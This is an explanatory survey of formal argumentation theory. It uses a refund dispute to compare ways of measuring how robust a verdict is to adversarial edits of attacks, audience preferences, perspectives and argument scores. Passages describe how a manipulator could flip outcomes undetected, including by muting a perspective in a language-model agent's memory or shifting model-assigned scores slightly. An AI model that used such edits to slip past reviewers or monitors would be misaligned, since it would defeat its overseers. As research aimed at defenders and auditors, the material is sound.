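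In a file where nobody has mentioned forgery, t stands alone. If an opponent could still make the forgery claim, and the count ignores any reply, t has one defeat point. This is worse than the last case above, where someone has made the claim and an unchallengeable confirmation has defeated it. Many scoring methods follow the principle that an unattacked argument must outrank an attacked one. Prakken shows that his measure violates this principle and most others in the literature, because those principles depend only on the shape of the current graph. His result seems right for adversarial settings, where an accusation already answered can be less dangerous than one still to come.

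The measure also depends on an argument's internal structure. An argument with one uncertain premise, one uncertain inference and one conclusion can be attacked in three places, and a second uncertain premise adds a fourth. Each place can add a defeat point, so a longer justification can be weaker even if every part of it is true.

*An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength* (2024) allows for replies, which the distance to change ignores. An opponent adds arguments that lower the target's status and a proponent adds arguments that restore it, for up to a fixed number of moves. A set of arguments counts as a defeat point only if the opponent can force a win. Suppose an opponent objects that the customer already got the money back, but a bank record would refute this. The objection creates a defeat point in a game of one move, but in a longer game the customer produces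 the bank record and removes it.

The customer loses if the rules let the opponent introduce both the objection and the bank record without recording that one attacks the other, because the customer then has nothing new to add. Prakken lets each application decide which omissions are allowed. Someone who controls how a system records attacks could therefore neutralise a good reply before anyone makes it.

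The measure counts successful manipulations regardless of their size. With two confirmations in the file, the defeat points are {t} and {c₁, c₂}, so the count is still 2, although an adversary who targets the confirmations needs two attacks instead of one. The measure also requires a list of everything people could still argue. A tribunal with strict rules of evidence might be able to compile one, but a system that takes arguments from the open web could not.

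### Edits that can never matter

Another approach is to prove that certain kinds of edit are safe in every graph. *A Principle-based Robustness Analysis of Admissibility-based Argumentation Semantics* (Rienstra, Sakama and colleagues, 2020) classifies seven semantics by how adding or removing one attack affects them. *Dynamics in Argumentation with Single Extensions* (Boella, Kaci and van der Torre) earlier studied such principles for semantics that always produce exactly one extension.

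These principles are easiest to state with the labels accepted, rejected and undecided. In a complete labelling, an argument is accepted exactly when all its attackers are rejected, and rejected exactly when at least one of its attackers is accepted. Under a persistence principle, a given kind of edit always leaves an existing labelling valid.

One principle that holds is that adding an attack on a rejected argument does not change the labelling. The rejected argument already has an accepted attacker, so it stays rejected whatever else attacks it, and no other argument has gained an attacker. In the refund file, t or b could attack b without changing any labels. The principle applies again after each such edit, so any number of them leaves the labels unchanged.

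The corresponding principle for two accepted arguments fails, because if an accepted argument c attacks t, then t can't remain accepted.

Adding an attack from a rejected argument on an accepted one can create a new labelling even if the old one remains valid. If b attacks c, for example, the loop allows a second labelling that accepts b and rejects t. Rienstra and colleagues therefore separate persistence principles from monotonicity principles, which concern whether an edit creates new labellings. A new labelling can end sceptical acceptance, so a defender would have to check both kinds of principle.

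Al Anaissy, Chen and colleagues, in *A Principle-Based Robustness Analysis of Labeling-Based Bipolar Argumentation Semantics*, extend the persistence principles to graphs with supports as well as attacks. They test seven semantics based on three interpretations of support: deductive, necessary and evidential. In all seven, adding an attack on a rejected argument preserves the labelling, but adding one between two accepted arguments can change it. The effect of adding a support depends more on the interpretation.

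Suppose the refund file also contains "the till log shows the sale", which is rejected because the log was corrupted. An adversary records that the till log supports the shop's confirmation. Under the "deductive" interpretation, accepting the log would require accepting the confirmation, but the log is rejected, so nothing changes. Under the "necessary" interpretation, accepting the confirmation requires accepting the log. The confirmation is therefore rejected, the forgery claim is accepted again and the customer loses the refund. A filter that inspects only new attacks would miss this manipulation, because the adversary added only apparent support for the customer's own evidence.

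These principles shorten the search for an argument's number, though they don't assign the number themselves. Of the seven attacks missing from the original refund file, three are certain to leave the existing labelling valid if added, so a program looking for the smallest edit that makes it invalid can try the other four first. Al Anaissy and colleagues note that an enforcement method for grounded semantics already uses this idea.

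### Distances between outcomes

It is also possible to leave the graph alone and measure how far apart its outcomes are. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2014), in *The Complexity of Repairing, Adjusting, and Aggregating of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, define the distance between two sets of arguments as the number of arguments that belong to one but not the other. They use it in three problems:

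- Repair starts with any set of arguments and looks for a non-empty extension within distance k of it. This is useful when the graph has changed and the old extension is no longer valid.
- Adjust starts with an extension and looks for another one within distance k that differs on a chosen argument. The graph stays the same.
- Center starts with two extensions at distance k from each other and looks for a third that is less than k from both. This could be a compromise between two people's positions.

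If an adversary deletes the attack from c to b, the accepted set changes from {c, t} to {b, c}, so the repair distance is 2. The original refund file has only one preferred extension, so Adjust has no solution there. If b also attacks c, the preferred extensions are {c, t} and {b}, and the distance between them is 3.

All three problems are hard even when k is small. Under the conjecture that Kim and colleagues rely on, no algorithm can solve them in a time that explodes only with k and otherwise grows as a fixed power of the graph's size. Such an algorithm does exist for stable semantics if no argument has more than a fixed number of neighbours, but the problems stay hard under preferred semantics even with that restriction.

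*Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) explains outcomes to users with a similar distance, the number of arguments whose labels differ. A counterfactual is the closest labelling in which the target's status changes, and a semifactual is the farthest one in which it stays the same.

Their example is a chef who offers fish or meat with white or red wine, but never white wine with meat. A vegetarian who is offered meat and red wine wants the closest menu without meat, which is fish and red wine. It changes two labels, whereas fish and white wine changes all four. Another customer liked the red wine but wants everything else to be as different as possible. The answer is again fish and red wine, this time as a semifactual. Grounded semantics never produces counterfactuals, because it gives only one labelling.

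These distances help someone choose between positions that the graph already allows. They don't measure manipulation, because the adversary changes the graph instead of choosing among its outcomes. In the original refund file, every outcome includes the refund, but deleting one attack creates an outcome without it. Conversely, if b and c attack each other, an outcome without the refund is only three labels away. But under preferred semantics, an adversary who can only add arguments that attack nothing already in the file can never end the refund's credulous acceptance.

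A small edit can also cause a large change in the outcome. In a chain of a hundred arguments, each attacking the next, the labels alternate between accepted and rejected. Adding one unattacked argument that attacks the first argument in the chain reverses all hundred labels. The number of reversed labels may affect detection, since a reviewer is more likely to notice a hundred reversals than two, but it does not measure the effort needed to cause them.

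### When the verdict survives but its explanation doesn't

In 2024 Rapberger and Toni studied whether explanations remain valid after edits that leave the extensions unchanged. For example, suppose that in the refund file with two confirmations, the system tells the customer that it granted the refund because the first employee confirmed the receipt. If an adversary deletes the attack from that confirmation to the forgery claim, the second confirmation still defeats the claim. The system accepts the same arguments as before, but its explanation is now wrong.

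A monitor that compares only the accepted sets would not detect this edit, even though the edit leaves the adversary one deletion away from overturning the verdict instead of two. Checking whether old explanations still hold could therefore give a defender an early warning.

A stricter kind of explanation is a set of arguments that keeps the target accepted no matter which other arguments someone removes. In the original refund file, {c, t} is such a set. If an adversary can only delete whole arguments, a defender can secure the verdict by protecting these two records. The guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who can delete single attacks or add new arguments.

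In scored graphs, an update can change which of two arguments is stronger without removing either. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) is about how to explain such reversals.

### How the measures can disagree

The table shows four measures for three versions of the refund file. The defeat points assume that new objections can target every argument and that each argument has one place to attack.

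| Measure | One confirmation | Two confirmations | One confirmation, two forgery claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deleted attacks that lose the refund | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Most harmless additions in a row, for admissible sets | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Defeat points of the refund | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance to the nearest outcome without the refund, in the same graph | none exists | none exists | none exists |

Two of these measures can also rank a pair of arguments in opposite order. Suppose Ada and Raj both want refunds. Someone has accused Ada of forging her receipt, and one confirmation defeats the accusation. Raj faces two accusations, that his receipt is forged and that the return period has ended, and two independent records defeat each accusation. An adversary can add unanswerable objections to the confirmation and the records, but can't attack the refund claims directly.

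Ada loses after one new attack. Raj loses only after two, because both records against the same accusation have to be defeated, so Raj's refund is firmer by the distance to change. But Ada's is firmer by Prakken's count, because it has one defeat point while Raj's has two, one for each pair of records.

The distance answers the question of how much the adversary has to do at a minimum. The count answers the question of how many separate routes a defender has to watch. Which ranking is more useful depends on how often objections succeed. Suppose the adversary objects to every confirmation and record, and each objection succeeds independently with probability p. Ada then loses with probability p, and Raj loses with probability

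1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴

Ada and Raj are equally likely to lose when p is about 0.62. If half of all objections succeed, Ada loses 50 per cent of the time and Raj about 44 per cent, which matches the ranking by distance. If 70 per cent succeed, Ada loses 70 per cent of the time and Raj about 74 per cent, so the count gives the better ranking.

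## Theorems on changing the audience instead of the arguments

Someone who can't edit the refund file may still be able to change the verdict by influencing the audience's values or altering the program's record of them.

### Values and audiences

*Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2002) gives the example of two people arguing about income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other objects because enterprise deserves a reward. Each can agree that the other's aim is good but rank their own higher, so neither has to withdraw their argument.

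Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) adds a set of values to the argument graph and assigns one value to each argument. An audience is a set of preferences between values that contains no cycles. Argument x defeats argument y for an audience if x attacks y and the audience doesn't prefer y's value to x's. An attack succeeds, for example, if both arguments promote the same value or if the audience has no preference between their values. Removing the attacks that fail leaves an ordinary argument graph, to which the usual semantics apply.

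An audience's preferences can disable attacks between arguments but can't create them. So an adversary who controls only the audience can't introduce a new objection or make the target argument attack itself. An argument that nothing attacks, such as the shop's confirmation, stays accepted whatever the audience prefers.

Bench-Capon's main example is a moral dispute. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and takes some from Carla's house while she is out. Each argument below attacks the one above it:

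1. Hal may take the insulin, because his life depends on it (value: life).
2. Taking it violates Carla's property rights (property).
3. It doesn't if Hal compensates her (property).
4. Hal may take it even if he can't pay, because nobody should die for being poor (life).

If the audience prefers life to property, argument 2 has no effect on argument 1, so Hal may take the insulin. If it prefers property to life, argument 4 has no effect on argument 3, and argument 3 defeats argument 2, so Hal may still take the insulin. Bench-Capon calls an argument that wins under every ranking "objectively acceptable".

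However, this doesn't protect the argument from manipulation. If the audience has no preference between life and property, every attack succeeds, so argument 4 defeats argument 3, argument 2 stands, and Hal loses. The adversary can therefore change the outcome by deleting a single preference, which makes the audience undecided, without winning it over to the other side.

Working out which arguments a given audience accepts is easy if no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report in *Value-based Argumentation* that deciding whether some audience accepts an argument is NP-complete, and deciding whether every audience does is coNP-complete. They also describe "critical" pairs of values, for which some audience that ranks the pair one way accepts the argument but no audience that ranks it the other way does. An adversary who found such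 a pair would know which preference to try to influence.

These results apply to programs that compute with a ranking of values, and real audiences behave differently. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports experiments with students who had no background in logic, including 64 undergraduates who judged a version of the insulin story. The students tended to accept the arguments that promoted their own values, regardless of the attacks and defeats they saw between arguments. They also often thought that a single argument promoted several values. A proof that a verdict survives two changed preferences is therefore little help in predicting how a jury would vote.

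### Counting changed preferences

Fazzinga and colleagues define a robustness degree that counts inserted and deleted preferences instead of edits to the graph. The changes must not create a cycle of preferences. Reversing a preference counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

In their example, an analyst is modelling a dispute over whether to give money to John, who is unemployed and has stopped looking for work:

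- a: "his family is poor, so we should help" (generosity)
- b: "paying people who make no effort encourages laziness" (fairness)
- c: "John did not let us check his family's income" (accountability)

Arguments a and b attack each other, and c attacks a. Ten more arguments, x1 to x10, promote ten further values, v1 to v10. Each of these arguments attacks a and is attacked by a. Arguments x10 and c also attack each other. The audience ranks every other value above generosity, and it ranks accountability above v10. An argument is accepted if it belongs to at least one admissible set.

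The audience's preference for accountability over v10 disables x10's attack on c, so c is accepted and x10 is not. If the adversary deletes that preference, c and x10 attack each other and each can defend itself, so both are credulously accepted. This single change alters x10's status, so x10's degree is 0. To get c rejected, the adversary must also insert the opposite preference, v10 over accountability, which disables c's attack on x10. That makes two changes, so c's degree is 1. If the system required sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics, c's degree would be 0, because after the deletion one preferred extension contains x10 instead of c.

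Argument b is much harder to dislodge. The adversary has to make a's attack on b succeed, stop b from answering it, and stop c and all ten x arguments from defending b by attacking a. The audience must therefore prefer generosity to every other value. Reversing the preferences takes 2 changes for fairness, 2 for accountability and 18 for v1 to v9. For v10, deleting its preference over generosity is enough, because the audience now ranks generosity above accountability and accountability above v10. The total is 23 changes, 12 deletions and 11 insertions, so b's degree is 22.

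| Argument | Status at the start | Fewest changes that alter it | Robustness degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | accepted | 23 | 22 |
| a | not accepted | 13 | 12 |
| c | accepted | 2 | 1 |
| x10 | not accepted | 1 | 0 |

Fazzinga and colleagues conclude that it is much safer to rely on b than on c, because an analyst is unlikely to be wrong about 23 preferences. This makes sense if the errors are independent, but all 23 changes result from moving generosity from the bottom of the ranking to the top. A campaign that convinced the audience that generosity matters most would make all of them at once.

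The degree also depends on how finely the analyst divides the values. Suppose x1 to x10 all promote the same value v, which the audience ranks above generosity and below accountability. The same attacks succeed as before, and the system accepts the same arguments. But the adversary can now get b rejected in five changes, by deleting three preferences that rank other values above generosity, then inserting generosity over fairness and generosity over accountability. The degree of b is therefore 4 instead of 22. If the dispute has only two values, the adversary can turn any set of preferences into any other in two changes, so the degree is 0 or 1 unless the verdict can't change. Bench-Capon thinks many disputes need only two values.

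Two logically equivalent descriptions of the same audience can give different degrees. Suppose the refund file contains only t and the forgery claim, and the audience grants the refund because it values customer goodwill over fraud prevention. An analyst could record this preference indirectly, as goodwill over speed and speed over fraud prevention. Deleting either of these makes the forgery claim's attack succeed, so the refund's degree is 0. If the analyst also records goodwill over fraud prevention, which follows from the other two, the adversary needs two deletions and the degree rises to 1.

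Fazzinga and colleagues defend this difference on the grounds that a preference the analyst wrote down expresses a belief about the audience, while an implied preference only follows from other beliefs. That is reasonable if analysts write down only what they have checked. However, it also lets whoever maintains the record raise the degree without learning anything new. If ten values form a single chain, one deletion is enough to remove the preference for the top value over the bottom one, but writing out every implied preference raises the number of deletions needed to nine. Degrees for two systems are comparable only if both record preferences by the same convention.

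### How hard the degree is to compute

Under the grounded semantics, checking that no set of k changes alters an argument's status is coNP-complete. Under the stable and preferred semantics, checking that an argument stays credulously accepted is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but checking that it stays unaccepted is only coNP-complete.

This difference comes from what an adversary has to prove. To show that a rejected argument can become accepted, the adversary only has to present the changed preferences and one admissible set containing the argument, both of which are quick to check. To show that an accepted argument can become rejected, the adversary has to present the changed preferences and prove that no admissible set contains the argument. The pattern reverses for sceptical acceptance, and checking that an argument stays unaccepted under the preferred semantics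 reaches the third level, the highest in the study.

The smallest change is easy to compute when the adversary can only delete an audience's preferences and wants to stop a certain set of arguments from being a stable extension. Deletions can only make more attacks succeed, so the set fails only if one of its members successfully attacks another. Such an attack is blocked as long as some chain of preferences leads from the attacked argument's value to the attacker's, so the adversary has to break every chain. Finding the fewest deletions that do this is a minimum-cut problem, which has fast algorithms. The same method works for admissible sets. It doesn't extend to an adversary who needs several attacks to succeed at once, because finding the fewest deletions that break the chains for several pairs of values is NP-hard in general.

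The number of values matters more in practice. Fazzinga and colleagues show that, for grounded semantics, a program can try every set of preference changes, and that n values give at most 2^(n²) sets. For three values this bound is 512, and each check is quick however many arguments there are. For ten values it is about 10^30. Having few values therefore makes the degree easy to compute, but it also keeps the degree low, because each preference then controls many attacks.

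### Muting a perspective

Changing the ranking of values can't disable an attack between two arguments that promote the same value. In *Choosing the Lens*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) study a manipulator who avoids this limit by choosing which perspectives count. In their motivating example, performance, reliability and finance reviewers judge a proposed change to a company's software by different standards. The proposal's sponsor can't change any reviewer's priorities but may have some influence over which reviews take place.

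In this model, each argument comes from one perspective, and the perspectives have a fixed ranking. An attack succeeds if the attacker's perspective is active and ranks at least as high as the target's. Otherwise, the attack is inverted, and the target defeats the attacker. Muting a perspective makes its arguments' attacks fail but does not remove the arguments. In control frameworks, by contrast, the manipulator chooses which arguments are present.

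Their worked example has four arguments, which one could read as follows:

- t (performance): "replace the database"
- a (performance): "tuning the old database would be enough"
- b (reliability): "freeze all database work until January"
- d (finance): "a freeze would cost more than an outage"

Arguments a and b attack t and each other, and d attacks b. The sponsor wants t accepted under the preferred semantics.

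When all three perspectives are active, no ranking of them puts t in an admissible set. The attack from a on t always succeeds, because both arguments come from the performance perspective. Only b could defend t, by defeating a. But if reliability ranks high enough for b to defeat a, b also defeats t, so no admissible set can contain both b and t.

Now suppose finance ranks above reliability and reliability above performance, and the sponsor mutes performance, the perspective that t itself comes from.

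| Attack | All perspectives active | Performance muted |
|---|---|---|
| a on t | succeeds | fails, so t defeats a |
| b on t | succeeds | succeeds |
| a on b | fails, so b defeats a | fails, so b defeats a |
| b on a | succeeds | succeeds |
| d on b | succeeds | succeeds |
| Accepted arguments | a and d | d and t |

Only the first row of attacks has changed. Nothing attacks d, and d defeats b, the last threat to t. The sponsor has won by cancelling the review that should have been the most sympathetic, because that review produced the most dangerous objection.

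With this ranking, three of the eight possible choices of active perspectives get t accepted, and all three leave out performance. A company that always held the performance review would therefore block this manipulation, even if the sponsor controlled the other two reviews. Sadowski and Chudziak include such mandatory perspectives in their general definition of the problem.

Software built on language models may be vulnerable in the same way. *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a proof of concept for an AI agent's memory, in which several copies of a language model store the same events from different perspectives. For example, the copy concerned with relationships might record a 15 per cent discount for a client as a sign of trust, the financial copy as a loss of margin, and the copy responsible for risk as a legal precedent. When a user asks whether to offer similar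 terms to the client's subsidiary, each copy proposes an interpretation and can attack those of the others. A program then computes the grounded extension.

The design doesn't specify how many perspectives there should be or who decides their boundaries. If nobody sets up a risk perspective, the legal objection never enters the graph. In this system, leaving out a perspective removes its arguments as well as its attacks, so the theorems about muting don't directly apply. But the danger is similar, and the user would see a record of attacks and defeats with nothing visibly wrong.

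### Why choosing what to mute is hard

For the grounded semantics with mandatory perspectives, Sadowski and Chudziak prove that deciding whether some choice of active perspectives gets a target accepted is NP-complete. As with enforcement under this semantics, the difficulty lies in finding the right choice.

Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a given formula. The formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each with three options, and at least one option in every clause must be true. Sadowski and Chudziak turn it into an argument graph:

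1. Each variable p becomes two arguments, "p" and "not p", which attack each other. Each of the two has its own perspective, which the manipulator can mute.
2. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks the target.
3. Each option attacks every clause argument in which it appears, so "p" attacks the argument for "p or q or not r".
4. The clause arguments and the target share a mandatory perspective. All perspectives rank equally, so an attack succeeds exactly when its source's perspective is active.

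The target is accepted only if each clause argument is defeated by an accepted option. If the manipulator leaves both "p" and "not p" active, they attack each other and neither enters the grounded extension. If both are muted, neither can defeat a clause argument. The manipulator therefore has to activate one and mute the other, which sets p to true or false. The manipulator can get the target accepted exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so the problem is hard for the same reason as enforcement.

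The proof needs two perspectives for every variable, whereas a company's review process might have only ten. Ten perspectives allow at most 1,024 choices, and a computer can work out the grounded extension for each almost instantly. The hardness result would therefore protect only a system with very many separate perspectives. For stable and preferred semantics the problem is also NP-complete, but it is already hard when every perspective is mandatory and the manipulator has no choice.

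Sadowski and Chudziak leave open how hard the grounded problem is when failed attacks are inverted and no perspectives are mandatory. They also don't settle what happens when muting has a cost or when several manipulators choose perspectives at the same time. Without costs, their yes-or-no question doesn't measure how many perspectives the manipulator has to mute, although in the database example the number is clearly one.

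### Inverting or deleting a failed attack

Bench-Capon's audiences delete an attack that fails, while the model of muted perspectives inverts it. In the database example, deletion would lead the company to accept a, d and t together. It would then accept both "replace the database" and "tuning the old database would be enough", although one attacks the other. Inversion prevents this because one side of every conflict defeats the other.

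Inverting failed attacks instead of deleting them also changes what a manipulator can do. Under deletion, muting every perspective removes all attacks, so every argument is accepted. Under inversion, muting every perspective reverses all attacks, so a target that attacks other arguments is now attacked by them. But muting a critic under inversion also makes the argument under attack defeat the critic's argument. Sadowski and Chudziak interpret this as resolving an unvoiced objection against the silenced party. Deletion seems closer to what happens when a company never asks a reviewer, since an objection that nobody raised has not been refuted.

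The two treatments allow different outcomes. With deletion, an ordinary audience can produce the same result as muting performance if the four arguments have different values and the audience ranks them in the order t, d, a, b. With inversion, muting performance gets both a and b rejected, which no audience can do under any assignment of values. An audience can only disable existing attacks, and b is the only argument that attacks a, so at least one of the two is always credulously accepted.

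*On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation* (Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares four treatments of failed attacks, using preferences that rank individual arguments instead of their values. The table applies each treatment to the refund file under the preferred semantics, with the forgery claim (b) ranked above the confirmation (c) and the refund (t).

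| Treatment of a failed attack | Preferred extensions | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Invert it | {b} | rejected |
| Delete it | {b, c} | rejected |
| Delete it only if the two arguments attack each other | {c, t} | still accepted |
| As in the row above, but add a reverse attack if only one argument attacks the other | {c, t} and {b} | credulously but not sceptically accepted |

Zaninotto and colleagues ask whether some ranking of the arguments gives every argument its desired label (accepted, rejected or undecided). They prove that an algorithm can answer this in polynomial time for all four treatments. Computational difficulty therefore doesn't protect a system from an adversary who can make unlimited changes to the ranking. Getting a single target accepted is even simpler if failed attacks are deleted or inverted. The adversary ranks the target above every other argument,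 and it is then accepted unless it attacks itself.

The third row, where preferences can settle only mutual attacks, is the interesting one for a defender. Zaninotto and colleagues prove that under this restriction a ranking can produce a labelling only if the original graph already allowed it. The adversary can still choose between labellings when the graph allows several, but the refund file has only one, so no ranking can change it. The drawback is that the audience's values lose much of their influence. All the attacks in Hal's case go in one direction, so an audience that puts life above property could no longer disregard the objection based on Carla's property rights.

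Fazzinga and colleagues expect most of their hardness results to hold for the other treatments with minor changes, but they leave it to future work to confirm this and to check whether the easy cases stay easy.

### Whether values can explain the changes

In another model, the context determines which attacks succeed. For example, an argument about safety may defeat one about cost during an emergency but not during routine planning. This model, called a context-dependent argumentation framework, consists of a single argument graph and a record of which attacks succeed in each context. Muted perspectives are one way to produce such a record.

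In *From Contexts to Values* (August 2026), Sadowski and Chudziak asked when values alone could account for the whole record. Each argument must keep the same value in every context, but each context can have its own audience. This time they deleted failed attacks, because an audience can't add attacks.

Their algorithm starts by giving every argument its own value and merges values only when necessary. Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks x. In the first context all three attacks succeed. Each argument's value must then rank at least as high as the next one's all the way round the cycle, which is possible only if all three values are the same. In the second context the attack from x on y fails, but an attack between arguments with the same value can't fail. So no assignment of values fits both contexts, even though each context has an explanation on its own.

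The program took five seconds to run the test on a record with 1,000 arguments, 100,000 attacks and 20 contexts that values could explain. Its results matched those of an exhaustive search on all 547,795 cases with three arguments and up to three contexts.

Sadowski and Chudziak then measured how often values can explain a random record. With three arguments, values could explain 54.9 per cent of records for one context, 10.5 per cent for two and 1.51 per cent for three. With five arguments and two contexts, they could explain 0.003 per cent. Every pattern of successes and failures was equally likely in these records. Real disputes are surely more orderly, so the percentages don't show how often values explain the behaviour of a system in use.

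The test could still help an auditor. Suppose a company says that its system reaches different verdicts in different departments only because the departments have different priorities. If no values fit the record, something other than priorities must determine which attacks succeed, and a muted perspective is one possibility. Passing the test proves much less, because if someone had manipulated the priorities themselves, the record would still fit some set of values.

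Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, had similarly asked whether several people who report different attacks between arguments could all have started from the same graph and applied different values. In their example, a city councillor considers banning diesel cars. The shared graph supports both a position with the ban and one without it. The councillor puts the environment and infrastructure above social fairness and the economy, which disables three attacks and settles the matter in favour of the ban. Airiau and colleagues found fast tests for many versions of the question, but not all.

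An auditor would also have to decide whether an audience may leave some values unranked. Sadowski and Chudziak require each audience to rank all of them. Without that requirement, the example with x, y and z can be explained simply by three arguments that promote different values, a first audience with no preferences, and a second that prefers y's value to x's. The percentages would therefore be higher if audiences could leave values unranked, and an auditor who insisted on full rankings could suspect manipulation where people were only undecided.

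## Algorithms for the smallest change in argument scores

An attack in a scored argument graph can succeed in part, whereas in the models with audiences it either succeeds or fails. An adversary may therefore be able to change the verdict by shifting one number slightly.

### From starting scores to final strengths

Several formulas can turn the starting scores in a scored argument graph into final strengths. One of the most common is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues proposed in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016). It first combines the final strengths of an argument's attackers (a₁, a₂ and so on) into an attack force A, and those of its supporters (s₁, s₂ and so on) into a support force S:

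A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

Without attackers A is 0, and without supporters S is 0. The argument's final strength then depends on its starting score v and on which force is larger:

- If A is at least as large as S, the final strength is v × (1 − (A − S)).
- If S is larger, the final strength is v + (1 − v) × (S − A).

A net attack lowers an argument's starting score by a share of that score, and net support raises it by a share of the gap between it and 1. If the graph has no cycles, a program can compute all the scores in one pass, starting from the arguments without attackers or supporters.

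Suppose the refund (t) starts at 0.8, the forgery claim (b) at 0.7 and the shop's confirmation (c) at 0.5:

1. Nothing attacks c, so it stays at 0.5.
2. The forgery claim drops to 0.7 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.35.
3. The refund drops to 0.8 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.52.

If the system accepts any claim with a final strength above 0.5, the customer narrowly gets the money. The customer would have lost if t had started at a neutral 0.5, as a claim can in ArgLLMs, because nothing in this file supports t, so its final strength can't exceed its starting score.

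### How little has to change

The refund fails if c's starting score falls by about 0.036, if b's rises by 0.05, or if t's own score falls by about 0.031. The figure for c comes from solving 0.8 × (1 − 0.7 × (1 − c)) = 0.5, which gives c ≈ 0.464. If a language model rates the arguments in whole percentage points, lowering the confirmation's rating from 50 to 46 is enough to make the refund fail. A model's ratings might vary by that much without any adversary.

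If the size of a manipulation is the sum of all changes to starting scores, the refund's distance to change is 0.031, because no combination of changes works with a smaller total than lowering t alone. If the adversary can't change t's score, the distance is 0.036.

Adding a second confirmation, also at 0.5, lowers the forgery claim to 0.175 and raises the refund to 0.66. Reducing one confirmation to 0 now lowers the refund only to 0.52, and raising the forgery claim's own score to 1 lowers it only to 0.6. An adversary who can change only the confirmations has to lower each by about 0.23, for a total of 0.46, which is 13 times as much as before. Lowering t's own score still requires the smallest change, now 0.194.

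In a tree-shaped graph, where each argument has only one route to the target, the formula also gives a lower bound on the distance to change. No step enlarges a change, so the target's strength can't move by more than the total change in starting scores. The distance is therefore at least the gap between the target's strength and the threshold. This gap is 0.02 with one confirmation and 0.16 with two, while the true distances are 0.031 and 0.194. The bound can be lower than the true distance, but a defender can compute it without any search.

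### The formula, the threshold and the distance

These numbers depend heavily on the formula. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses DF-QuAD and two alternatives, one of which is quadratic energy. Quadratic energy adds up the attackers' strengths and subtracts the supporters'. If the result x is positive, the argument loses a share x² / (1 + x²) of its starting score. With this formula, b in the refund file falls only to 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56, and t ends at about 0.609.

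| Single change that makes the refund fail at a threshold of 0.5 | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the refund's starting score by | 0.031 | 0.143 |
| Lower the confirmation's starting score by | 0.036 | impossible |
| Raise the forgery claim's starting score by | 0.050 | 0.268 |
| Add an unanswered objection to the refund with a score of | 0.038 | 0.215 |

Under quadratic energy, an adversary could delete the confirmation and the refund would still pass, with a score of 0.537. Under DF-QuAD, the refund's score would drop to 0.24. This is because an attacking argument with strength 1 reduces its target's score to 0 under DF-QuAD but only halves it under quadratic energy.

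Quadratic energy is not always the safer formula. At a threshold of 0.6, it still accepts the refund, but lowering t's starting score by 0.012 is enough to reverse the verdict. DF-QuAD rejects the refund at that threshold, and the customer would need to raise t's score by more than 0.123 to change this. An adversary who can edit the settings could also change the verdict by switching the formula or the threshold, without editing any scores.

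*Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) examines a scoring formula that counts attackers and defenders at every distance from an argument. In one of the paper's examples, an attack raises its target's score by 0.11. The formula also divides by a number that depends on the whole graph, so adding arguments with no connection to the target can change the target's score. These weaknesses would make the formula a poor choice for a system that accepts submissions from strangers.

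The choice of distance affects what a defender looks for. If distance is the sum of the changes to all scores, the smallest manipulation of the refund under DF-QuAD moves one score by 0.031. If it is the largest change to any single score, the smallest manipulation moves all three scores by about 0.0125 each. A monitor that flags changes above 0.02 in any score would catch the first manipulation and miss the second. Neither distance accounts for how hard each score is to move. An outsider may find it easier to raise the forgery claim's score by 0.05, with a more convincing letter, than to lower the refund's own score by 0.031.

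### Searching larger graphs

Simple algebra is enough for three arguments, but larger graphs need a search. In *CE-QArg*, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024) searched for small changes to starting scores that give a target argument a desired strength, and tested their method on random graphs. They call such a change a counterfactual explanation because it describes what would have had to be different. For a rejected loan application, it could show which score needed to be higher.

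Kampik and colleagues generalised the task from one target to a ranking of several arguments. Their method takes a list of arguments whose starting scores may change and looks for new scores that produce the desired ranking. It can also handle a threshold. To require that the target score below 0.5, for example, a user adds an unconnected argument with a starting score of 0.5, which no other argument can strengthen or weaken, and asks for the target to rank below it.

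Changing scores provably can't produce some rankings. The order of two arguments is fixed if no changeable argument has a path to either of them. It is also fixed if the two have exactly the same attackers and supporters and their own scores can't change. For example, if two customers' claims rest on the same evidence, an adversary who can only change the scores of that evidence can't move one customer ahead of the other.

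When a solution may exist, the program nudges each changeable score, records whether the ranking gets closer to the desired one, and adjusts all the scores accordingly. It repeats this up to 100 times and stops as soon as the ranking matches the desired one. The result isn't necessarily the smallest change, so it gives only an upper limit on the distance to change. A failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists, because the program can get stuck. If an argument affects the target by several routes, raising its score by 0.1 can help the target while raising it by 0.11 hurts it.

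The tests used random graphs of 59 to 104 arguments, arranged in layers, with every argument linked to all those in the next layer. The program had to put the arguments in the last layer into a given order. There were four graph shapes, two with three arguments to rank and two with eight, and 100 graphs of each shape. The table gives the success rates under DF-QuAD for both shapes at each number.

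| Scores the program could change | Three arguments to rank | Eight arguments to rank |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 0% and 3% | 0% and 0% |
| Intermediate layers only | 83% and 87% | 33% and 24% |
| All layers | 100% and 100% | 100% and 99% |

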